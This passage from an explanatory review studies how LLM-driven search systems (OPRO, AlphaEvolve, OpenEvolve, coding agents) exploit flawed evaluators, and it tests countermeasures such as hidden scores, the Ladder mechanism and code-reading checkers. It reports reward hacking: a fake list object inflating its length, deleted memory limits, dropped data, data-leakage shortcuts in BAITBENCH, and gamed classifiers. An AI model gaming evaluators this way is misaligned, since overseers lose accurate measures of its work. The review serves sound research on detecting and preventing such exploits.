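| Reinforcement learning | The model's weights change, and the prompt adds new rules | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

The EvoPrompt-style search used selection but printed no scores, and it found more than half of the known loopholes. But independent attempts did as well on the real regulations and slightly better in the fictional worlds. Selection had a clear advantage only on the planted loopholes in realistic settings, where it found 8 percentage points more. That group had 20 systems, so some of this difference could be chance.

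The model must have found many of the loopholes using its existing knowledge and the task description. It may have read about the loopholes in real regulations during training. This is less likely for the fictional worlds, although the underlying tricks could still be familiar.

The task description also contained the scoring rule. In a system about social media, for example, it listed one point per 1,000 views and a penalty of 10 points if the platform removed the content. A model that knows this can look for a way to get views without breaking the written rules, even if it can't see how earlier strategies scored. Hiding those scores would therefore keep little from it.

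When Liu and colleagues directly asked the model to hack the system and find a loophole, it often refused, but it almost never refused when they asked for a high-scoring strategy, even though the resulting strategies used loopholes. Asking a model to maximise a score may therefore lead to exploits even if the prompt doesn't ask it to cheat.

These percentages measure how many different loopholes a method found, not how often a search produces an exploit. A language model decided whether each strategy matched an amendment, and it agreed with human labels in 93 of 100 cases, so matching errors are probably not a major problem. But many strategies from the EvoPrompt-style search were implausible. On the real regulations, their average feasibility was 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 2.78 for iterative prompting. The researchers think the search made up institutional details. A made-up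 detail may raise a simulated score without being a usable loophole.

### Exploits in program search

Reports from people who use program search give the clearest examples of exploits but the weakest evidence about what causes them. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) observed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. The researchers call exploits a "frequent failure pattern" but do not count them. One participant said that when a run seemed to be going well, it was often cheating.

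Another participant said that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length". In Python, a program can define an object that behaves like a list but reports an arbitrary length. Suppose the task is to place as many points as possible with no three on a line. The evaluator checks every point it can read from the list, then uses the reported length as the score. A candidate could supply three valid points and report a length of 1,000.

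A random change to a program is unlikely to produce this. The model probably either read the evaluator's code or guessed that it would measure the length of a list, which is a natural way to count points. AlphaEvolve can't modify the evaluation function, but the trick doesn't require that. A visible score of 1,000 would show the model that the trick had worked, and the model might then build on it. The model could not have got the trick from scores unless an earlier candidate had used something similar.

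Bäuerle and colleagues also describe programs that returned an unexpected type of value to get a high score. Such a program could start as an ordinary mistake. For example, a function might return text where the evaluator expects a number, and the evaluator might mishandle the text and return a high score. Selection would then preserve the mistake whether or not the proposer saw the score.

In their study of computer systems research, Cheng and colleagues found several kinds of exploits. One task was to spread the work of a large language model's "experts", the parts that handle different inputs, evenly across graphics processors. A candidate achieved a very even spread by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The researchers then changed the evaluator to require at least one copy of every expert. In another task, which was to improve teams of language-model agents, some candidates skipped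 a stage of the evaluation.

Other exploits depended on how much code the model could change. On the task of assigning models to graphics processors, OpenEvolve deleted the variable that set the memory limit. The new program caught the resulting error and continued without a limit. On the task of copying data between cloud providers, a candidate left out some of the data, which cut costs by 90%. The proposer was supposed to improve only one function in that task, but it was allowed to rewrite the whole file.

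Cheng and colleagues report that exploits were significantly more frequent and harder to notice when the model could rewrite whole files than when it could edit only selected parts. They give no counts, but the comparison is still useful evidence about the effect of edit access, because OpenEvolve normally shows scores in both modes. Visible scores may have helped the model find these exploits, but being able to rewrite whole files made some of them possible.

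Exploits were also common before language models took part in such searches. In an often-cited example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to collect checkpoint rewards and never finished the race. Its training algorithm used the rewards to change its behaviour, without the agent reading a printed score.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented from the accounts of the scientists involved. Many come from reinforcement learning, where an algorithm adjusts a model to earn more reward. The paper follows an earlier collection by Lehman and colleagues about evolutionary algorithms, many of which also surprised their designers. Dharna and colleagues argue that these problems persist with large pretrained models, which can make them worse.

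The older exploits show that optimization can find flaws without a proposer that reads scores, but not whether a proposer that reads them would find more. We can't tell from a collection of surprising cases, because its editors chose interesting cases and left out the many ordinary runs. Even if most of the recent cases came from systems with visible scores, that could be because most recent systems show scores.

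### What each comparison varied

The table lists what differed between the conditions in each study. For the loophole search, it covers only the EvoPrompt-style method and independent attempts.

| Evidence | Selection by score | Scores in the prompt | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPRO's display ablation | Yes | In two of three versions | The display, without a count of exploits |
| Essay revision | No | Yes, with advice | The history that the author and judge saw |
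| Checklist task | No | With repeated attempts only | Reward, reflection and past attempts together |
| Loophole search | In the EvoPrompt-style search only | No, as far as the algorithm shows | Selection and the use of past strategies |
| Systems research | Yes | Yes | How much code the model could change |
| AlphaEvolve reports | Yes | Probably | Nothing controlled |

The checklist task is the strongest evidence that feedback in the prompt can lead a model to exploits, because the model's weights stayed the same and there was no selection between candidates. This result makes it plausible that visible scores also lead to exploits. But in the loophole search, a model found many flaws without seeing scores, so hiding scores would probably not prevent exploits in general.

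### An experiment that isolates the display

A direct test would vary only the score display and keep selection the same. In the arithmetic example from the first section, the search could use the flawed evaluator, while a stricter evaluator that grades only the final line is kept out of it. The experiment would have five steps.

1. The researchers prepare the same starting instructions for every run. The meta-prompt describes the task but not the marking rule, and the proposer has no access to the evaluator's code or the small model's outputs.
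2. They assign each run at random to one of four displays: unsorted candidates without scores, sorted candidates without scores, sorted candidates with scores in 20 buckets, or sorted candidates with exact scores.
3. In every run, the controlling program uses exact scores and the same rule to choose which candidates to keep and show. Each run produces the same number of new candidates, for example 100.
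4. The researchers test all candidates with the strict evaluator. People who don't know which display a run used then read every candidate that scores much better under the flawed rule.
5. The main result is the share of runs in each condition that produce at least one confirmed exploit.

The researchers should define an exploit before they see the results. An ordinary instruction might also score slightly higher under the flawed rule, for example because the small model sometimes adds a comment after a correct answer. They could first measure this difference on ordinary instructions, then set the threshold for an exploit well above it.

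The test should count runs that find an exploit instead of candidates that use one. Once a run finds an exploit, it may produce dozens of variations, which are not independent evidence. Recording whether the prompt for each exploit contained an earlier exploit would still be useful, because visible scores might make the first discovery more likely, or they might only make the proposer copy an existing exploit more often.

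Exploits may be rare, so the experiment would have to be large. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between exploit rates of 5% and 10%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 435 independent runs per condition, or 1,740 runs for four conditions. At $15 a run, the upper limit that Cheng and colleagues give for six of their ten systems tasks, the total would be about $26,000.

This number is enough for one planned comparison, such as exact scores against sorted candidates without scores. Comparing each of the other three displays with exact scores, and correcting for the extra tests, would require about 580 runs per condition. A task with more frequent exploits would require fewer runs. For example, it takes about 82 runs per condition to distinguish a 40% exploit rate from a 20% rate.

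The share of runs that find an exploit also depends on their length. If every candidate is equally likely to be an exploit and 5% of 100-candidate runs find one, the chance per candidate is about 1 in 2,000. At that rate, 56% of 1,600-candidate runs would find an exploit. A rate of 10% in the short runs would correspond to 81% in the long ones. With even more candidates, nearly every run would find an exploit under any display, and the difference between displays would disappear. Recording how many candidates each run needed to reach its first exploit would avoid this problem.

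A higher exploit rate with exact scores could have two explanations. The scores could give the proposer information about the flaw, or they could make the whole search more effective, so that it finds both good honest candidates and exploits sooner. The strict evaluator would help distinguish these explanations because it also measures honest progress. If exact scores led to more exploits but no more honest progress, showing them would have specifically favoured exploits. If both increased, a designer would have to decide whether the faster progress was worth the extra risk.

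Like OPRO's ablation, the full runs can't show how strongly the display affects a single proposal. A second test with a fixed list of candidates would measure this directly. The list could contain several honest instructions with scores between 70 and 75 and one mild exploit with a score of 84, "List every whole number from 0 to 100, then answer." The researchers would show this list in each of the four formats and count how often the proposer suggests listing a longer range of numbers.

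Researchers could also use unsorted lists and, in some prompts, swap the exploit's score with that of an honest instruction. If the proposer extended the range just as often when the exploit appeared to score 73, it would be imitating an unusual example rather than responding to its high score. This test would need many different lists, because repeated samples from one list show only how the model responds to that list.

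The full experiment could also test the effect of access to the evaluator's code by including it in the prompt for half of the runs in each condition. A proposer that can read the code might find the flaw equally often under all four displays, while one that can't might depend on the scores to find it. Researchers who tested only one display and one level of access could easily mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

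## What can be withheld from the model, and at what cost?

A controlling program can choose candidates by their exact scores but show the proposer only ranks or buckets, only whether each candidate beat the best so far, or nothing. The table compares these displays when a candidate is a list of yes-or-no answers to 261 hidden questions, as in the earlier example. The last column covers a proposer that changes one answer and tries to determine whether the new one is right.

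| Display | Information lost | Can the proposer check one changed answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | None | Yes |
| 20 buckets | Differences within a bucket | Only near the edge of a bucket |
| Ranks | The scores and the gaps between them | Yes, if the list includes both versions |
| Whether it beat the best so far | How all other candidates compare | Yes, if it changes an answer in the best list |
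| Nothing, in random order | Scores and ranking | No |

Ranks hide less than buckets for this purpose. If the prompt lists both versions, their order shows whether the change helped, even though their scores differ by only 0.38 points. Reporting whether a proposal beat the best one so far can reveal just as much. When the proposer changes one answer in the best list, the report shows whether the new answer or the old one is right.

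A proposer that sees no scores can't use them to check its guesses, but selection by score can still fit the candidates to the hidden questions. Hiding scores therefore does more to prevent deliberate probing than to prevent overfitting to the sample. It also removes whatever benefit the scores bring to the search, which ranged from a visible advantage in OPRO to almost nothing in Kwon and colleagues' tests.

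### The Ladder mechanism

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder mechanism so that small changes in a submission produce no response. The original version uses error rates. In terms of accuracy, it has four steps:

1. The organiser chooses a margin η, for example 5 percentage points.
2. The evaluator calculates the exact accuracy of each submission but keeps it private.
3. If the accuracy is more than η above the last reported best, the mechanism rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and reports it as the new best. The first submission always gets a report.
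4. Otherwise, the mechanism repeats the last reported best.

The table applies these steps to five instructions from the arithmetic example, with a margin of 5 points.

| Submission | Exact score | Score it must exceed | Reported best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question. | 61.25 | None | 60 |
| Be careful. | 62.50 | 65 | 60 |
| Think step by step. | 71.75 | 65 | 70 |
| Write out each calculation first. | 74.25 | 75 | 70 |
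| List every whole number from 0 to 10,000, then answer. | 99.00 | 75 | 100 |

The report doesn't change after the fourth submission, so it doesn't show the proposer that this instruction scored 2.5 points higher than the third. If that difference is not due to chance, the proposer misses an improvement.

The Ladder also blocks the trick of testing single answers at the edge of a bucket. The threshold rises by at least 5 points as soon as a list crosses it, so small changes to the list just below the old threshold no longer affect the report.

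Blum and Hardt's guarantee depends on how rarely the report changes. With a 5-point margin, it can rise only about 20 times before it reaches 100%. A short record of which submissions raised it, and to what value, therefore describes all the feedback a contestant received. Few such records are possible, so a standard bound on sampling error can cover all of them at once. For *n* randomly drawn questions and *t* submissions, the result is:

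P(|*A* − *R*| > ε + η) ≤ exp(−2ε²*n* + (1/η + 2) log(4*t*/η) + 1)

Here *A* is the highest true accuracy among the submissions so far, *R* is the reported best, and ε is an allowance for sampling error. The bound holds no matter how the contestant uses earlier reports. With a well-chosen margin, the error bound grows very slowly with the number of submissions. On 4,000 questions, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 raises the Ladder's error bound by about 13%, while the error that the boosting attack can cause on an ordinary leaderboard grows about tenfold.

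The guarantee is weak for small test sets. With a 5-point margin and 1,600 submissions, the formula requires about 52,500 questions to keep the reported score within 10 points of the true score with 95% probability, so it gives no useful guarantee for OPRO's 261 questions.

The mechanism did much better in practice than this worst case. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own margin, equal to the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the best one on the same questions. For two instructions that disagree on 10% of 261 questions, that margin would be about 2 points. In their simulated boosting attack, the reported score rose no more than luck alone could explain with that many random lists. When they replayed the submissions from the photo-quality contest, the top ten changed only by a few swapped places.

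### Using the Ladder in a search

The guarantee applies only if new submissions depend on the hidden questions solely through the reports. It no longer applies if the controlling program shows the model Ladder reports but selects parents by exact score, because the choice of parents reveals more about the questions. To keep the guarantee, the program would have to replace its best candidate only when the report rises. In the example, it would discard "Write out each calculation first." and continue from "Think step by step."

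The Ladder can't correct a flawed marking rule either. The number-listing instruction easily exceeds the threshold, which raises the reported best to 100 and the threshold to 105. No legitimate instruction can score above 105, so the exploit also ends all useful feedback.

*EvoRank* (Patel and Patel, 2026) suggests that reducing noise in the evaluator can matter more than filtering noise out of the feedback. In its experiment, a language model rewrote the training objective of a system that ranks hotels for search queries. The candidates improved steadily on the data used for selection. But on about 60,000 other queries, the final gains in nDCG@10, the ranking measure described earlier, were only 0.0004 to 0.0014, smaller than the noise in the selection scores (about ±0.007 to ±0.009).

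Patel and Patel then added feedback that marked a change as significant only when it was larger than the noise. Across three runs, this made no measurable difference to the gains on other queries. The test did not isolate the effect of withholding information, because the prompt still contained scores and the new feedback included extra diagnostics. Increasing the number of queries used to score each candidate from 1,600 to 6,000 halved the noise and tripled the gain on other queries.

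### Holding back test cases

A designer can also show detailed results on some cases and little or nothing on others. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt optimizer, ReASearch, that divides its data this way. An agent can read every response on the training questions. It also chooses when to call a separate validation tool, which returns only the overall accuracy to reduce overfitting.

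ReASearch outperformed GEPA on new questions from all four of its prompt-optimization tasks, by 1.3 points on both mathematics sets, 1.8 on questions that require several facts, and 11.1 on tasks in a computer terminal. But the two systems differ in many ways, and Li and colleagues did not test a version that revealed individual validation results, so the effect of hiding them is unknown.

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is stricter about its final test but hides almost nothing before it. It tested nine models on improving the program that controls a fixed language-model agent. During the search, each model could inspect the scores, the agent's actions and even the expected answers on 160 validation tasks. The final test, a separate set of 448 tasks, ran only after the model had finished, and the model received no results from it.

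All nine models improved the agent on the held-out tasks. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the agent's score from 29.7 to 46.3. Gains can therefore carry over to new tasks even when the model sees detailed feedback, although each model had only one run. The held-out tasks are a fair test only if nobody uses their results to guide further search.

Testing on new cases reveals an exploit only if those cases lack the flaw it relies on. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) describes a task of planning data transfers between cloud providers in which the simulator took prices from the submitted plan instead of the real network. A plan could therefore pass the coverage checks and be charged a fraction of its true cost. Running the plan again gave the same false result. Only comparing the submitted network with the real one revealed the problem.

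### Barring exploits from the next round

Removing an exploit after the search may be too late, because selection can spread it first. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* reports one run, on a task of scheduling database transactions, in which the 69 highest-ranked programs all used the same exploit. More than a third of all candidates had reached the exploit's score, and the search had used much of its budget on variations of a useless program.

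*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes a program-search system called Vesper. After Vesper's evaluator scores a program, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs that the agent flags can't become parents, however high their scores.

The researchers tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a unit square, with two runs per condition and the same token budget for each. In some conditions, the agents could also query a database of past attempts, including their scores and code changes.

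| Model writing the programs | Database of past attempts | Programs flagged | Best score with the check | Best score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Ishibashi and colleagues write that the check improved results with the stronger model, but the best score was the same with and without the check in one condition and worse with it in the other. The check also uses tokens that would otherwise go to the search. With GPT-5.2-codex and no database, Vesper produced an average of 338 programs with the check and 452 without it.

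The last column makes the unchecked search look safer than it was. With GPT-5.2-codex, the search's highest raw scores were above ten billion, and the researchers removed every score above 3 before reporting the best. This limit can't reject a valid packing, because the circles' total area can't exceed 1 and the sum of 26 radii is therefore at most √(26/π) ≈ 2.88. But it would miss any exploit with a plausible score, while an agent reading the code might catch one.

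The researchers don't report how many of the flagged programs were honest or how many exploits the second agent missed. The agent flagged none of the roughly 376 programs by GPT-5.1-codex-mini, so its false-alarm rate on that model's programs was probably below 1%. Programs by a stronger model may be harder to judge.

The share of flagged programs was about twice as high when GPT-5.2-codex could query the database. This might mean that access to past results encourages exploits, but the database contained much more than scores, and two runs per condition are too few to tell.

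### Comparing candidates instead of scoring them

When the evaluator is a language model or a trained classifier, a designer can replace its scores with comparisons between candidates. Dharna and colleagues include an account from Rainbow Teaming, a search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. A classifier scored each answer by estimating the probability that it was unsafe. The search found strange prompts that led the classifier to mark safe answers as unsafe, and these prompts filled the archive. The researchers switched to a judge that compares answers and found it more resistant, but the account gives no figures.

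Comparisons can also be more accurate than separate scores. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), a study of learning from comparisons alone, found with two language-model judges that direct comparisons agreed with the true reward more often than comparisons based on scores. One judge gave so many scores of 0 or 9 that half of the relevant pairs were tied, but only 2.7% were tied when it ranked the same items in groups. Overall accuracy was still modest, partly because the true reward did not fully match the stated goal.

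*Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests comparisons inside GEPA and two program-search systems. A language model compares the outputs of a parent and its child on three training examples, and the system accepts the child if the child wins at least as many comparisons as the parent. In the Adaptive Focus version, validation scores still determine which accepted candidates become parents. The Soft Elo version replaces those scores with chess-style ratings that rise and fall with each comparison.

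Across three configurations of Qwen models and four prompt-optimization tasks, Adaptive Focus outperformed the original GEPA in 11 of 12 cases. In the other case, accuracy fell from 79.2% to 66.0%. Soft Elo did better than GEPA in six cases, tied in one and did worse in five, where the largest drop was from 77.0% to 59.3%. Comparisons therefore worked well for accepting changes, but removing validation scores altogether was riskier.

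Liu and colleagues measured accuracy, not exploits, so their results don't show that comparisons are harder to exploit. A judge that favours certain keywords could favour them in a comparison too. Comparisons can also reveal the evaluator's information, since Gallego proved that a series of them can reveal which cases a test contains.

Sometimes withholding information from the judge is more useful. In ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles, one language model wrote puzzles and another labelled the skills they required. Dharna and colleagues report that the first model began adding comments that listed skills the puzzle didn't need, and the second model copied the list. The developers solved this by showing the second model only the code.

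### Telling the model that the score is not the goal

Giving the model an instruction takes almost no effort and leaves all the feedback in place. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an instruction could stop coding agents from taking shortcuts. The agents improved prediction programs for three kinds of artificial data and could see their score on a public test set. The researchers planted a shortcut in each task that raised this score but did not work on a hidden test set.

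In one task, the same users or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test set, so an agent could look up a user's past values instead of learning a pattern that applied to new users. In another, the public test set contained near-copies of training examples. In the third, the labels were coin flips, so any score reliably above 50% had to come from fitting the public labels.

In half of the runs, the agents were told only to get the best score. In the other half, they were also told that an improvement did not count if it came from leakage, duplicates, overlapping users or similar shortcuts, and that they should discard such results and report the problem. The table shows how often a language-model judge decided that the final program used a shortcut, averaged over two judges.

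| Agent | Score only | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| All agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The overall reduction was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.5). GPT-5.4 accounts for most of it, and the other six agents averaged a reduction of only about 3 points. The increase for DeepSeek could be due to chance.

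The rate without the rule may overstate how often agents knowingly cheated. Looking up a user's past values is ordinary practice when a system will serve the same users again, and the first prompt didn't specify that the system would serve new ones. The rule named this shortcut, so the 54.0% rate with the rule is harder to attribute to misunderstanding.

The rule changed what the agents wrote more than what they submitted. In 282 of 552 matched pairs of runs, the agent used a shortcut both with and without the rule. Among those pairs with usable records, the agent openly questioned the method's validity in 9.7% of runs without the rule and 26.5% of runs with it. In a smaller test, Prasad and colleagues had agents label every experiment as valid, invalid or unsure. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, agents used a shortcut in 56.3% of those with this step and 55.6% of those without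 it.

Some of these judgments are uncertain. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, but each matched human reviewers in only 19 of 25 cases chosen mostly for their difficulty. The agents could also read the data and run their own code, so the results may not apply to a proposer that sees only past candidates and scores.

### When full display makes sense

The case for showing exact scores is strongest in mathematical problems with a reliable evaluator. In circle packing, for example, there are no hidden test cases for the proposer to overfit. If the evaluator rejects every packing with an overlap or a circle outside the square, a higher score means a better packing.

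Late improvements in these problems are often tiny. Li and colleagues' system reached 2.636 for 26 circles and 2.940 for 32, compared with the best human results of 2.635 and 2.939. A Ladder with a margin of 0.01 would not have reported either improvement.

Rounding can hide large gains too. The Heilbronn problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. For 14 points, Li and colleagues report a score of 0.01606 for AdaEvolve with GPT-5 and 0.02429 for their own system with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The second score is 51% higher, but both round to 0.02 at two decimals.

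However, a simple scoring formula does not by itself make it safe to show the proposer exact scores. Vesper's scores above ten billion came from the same circle-packing problem, where no valid score can exceed 2.88. Exact scores would have made those programs look extremely successful to the proposer, so the evaluator has to reject invalid packings before it returns a score.
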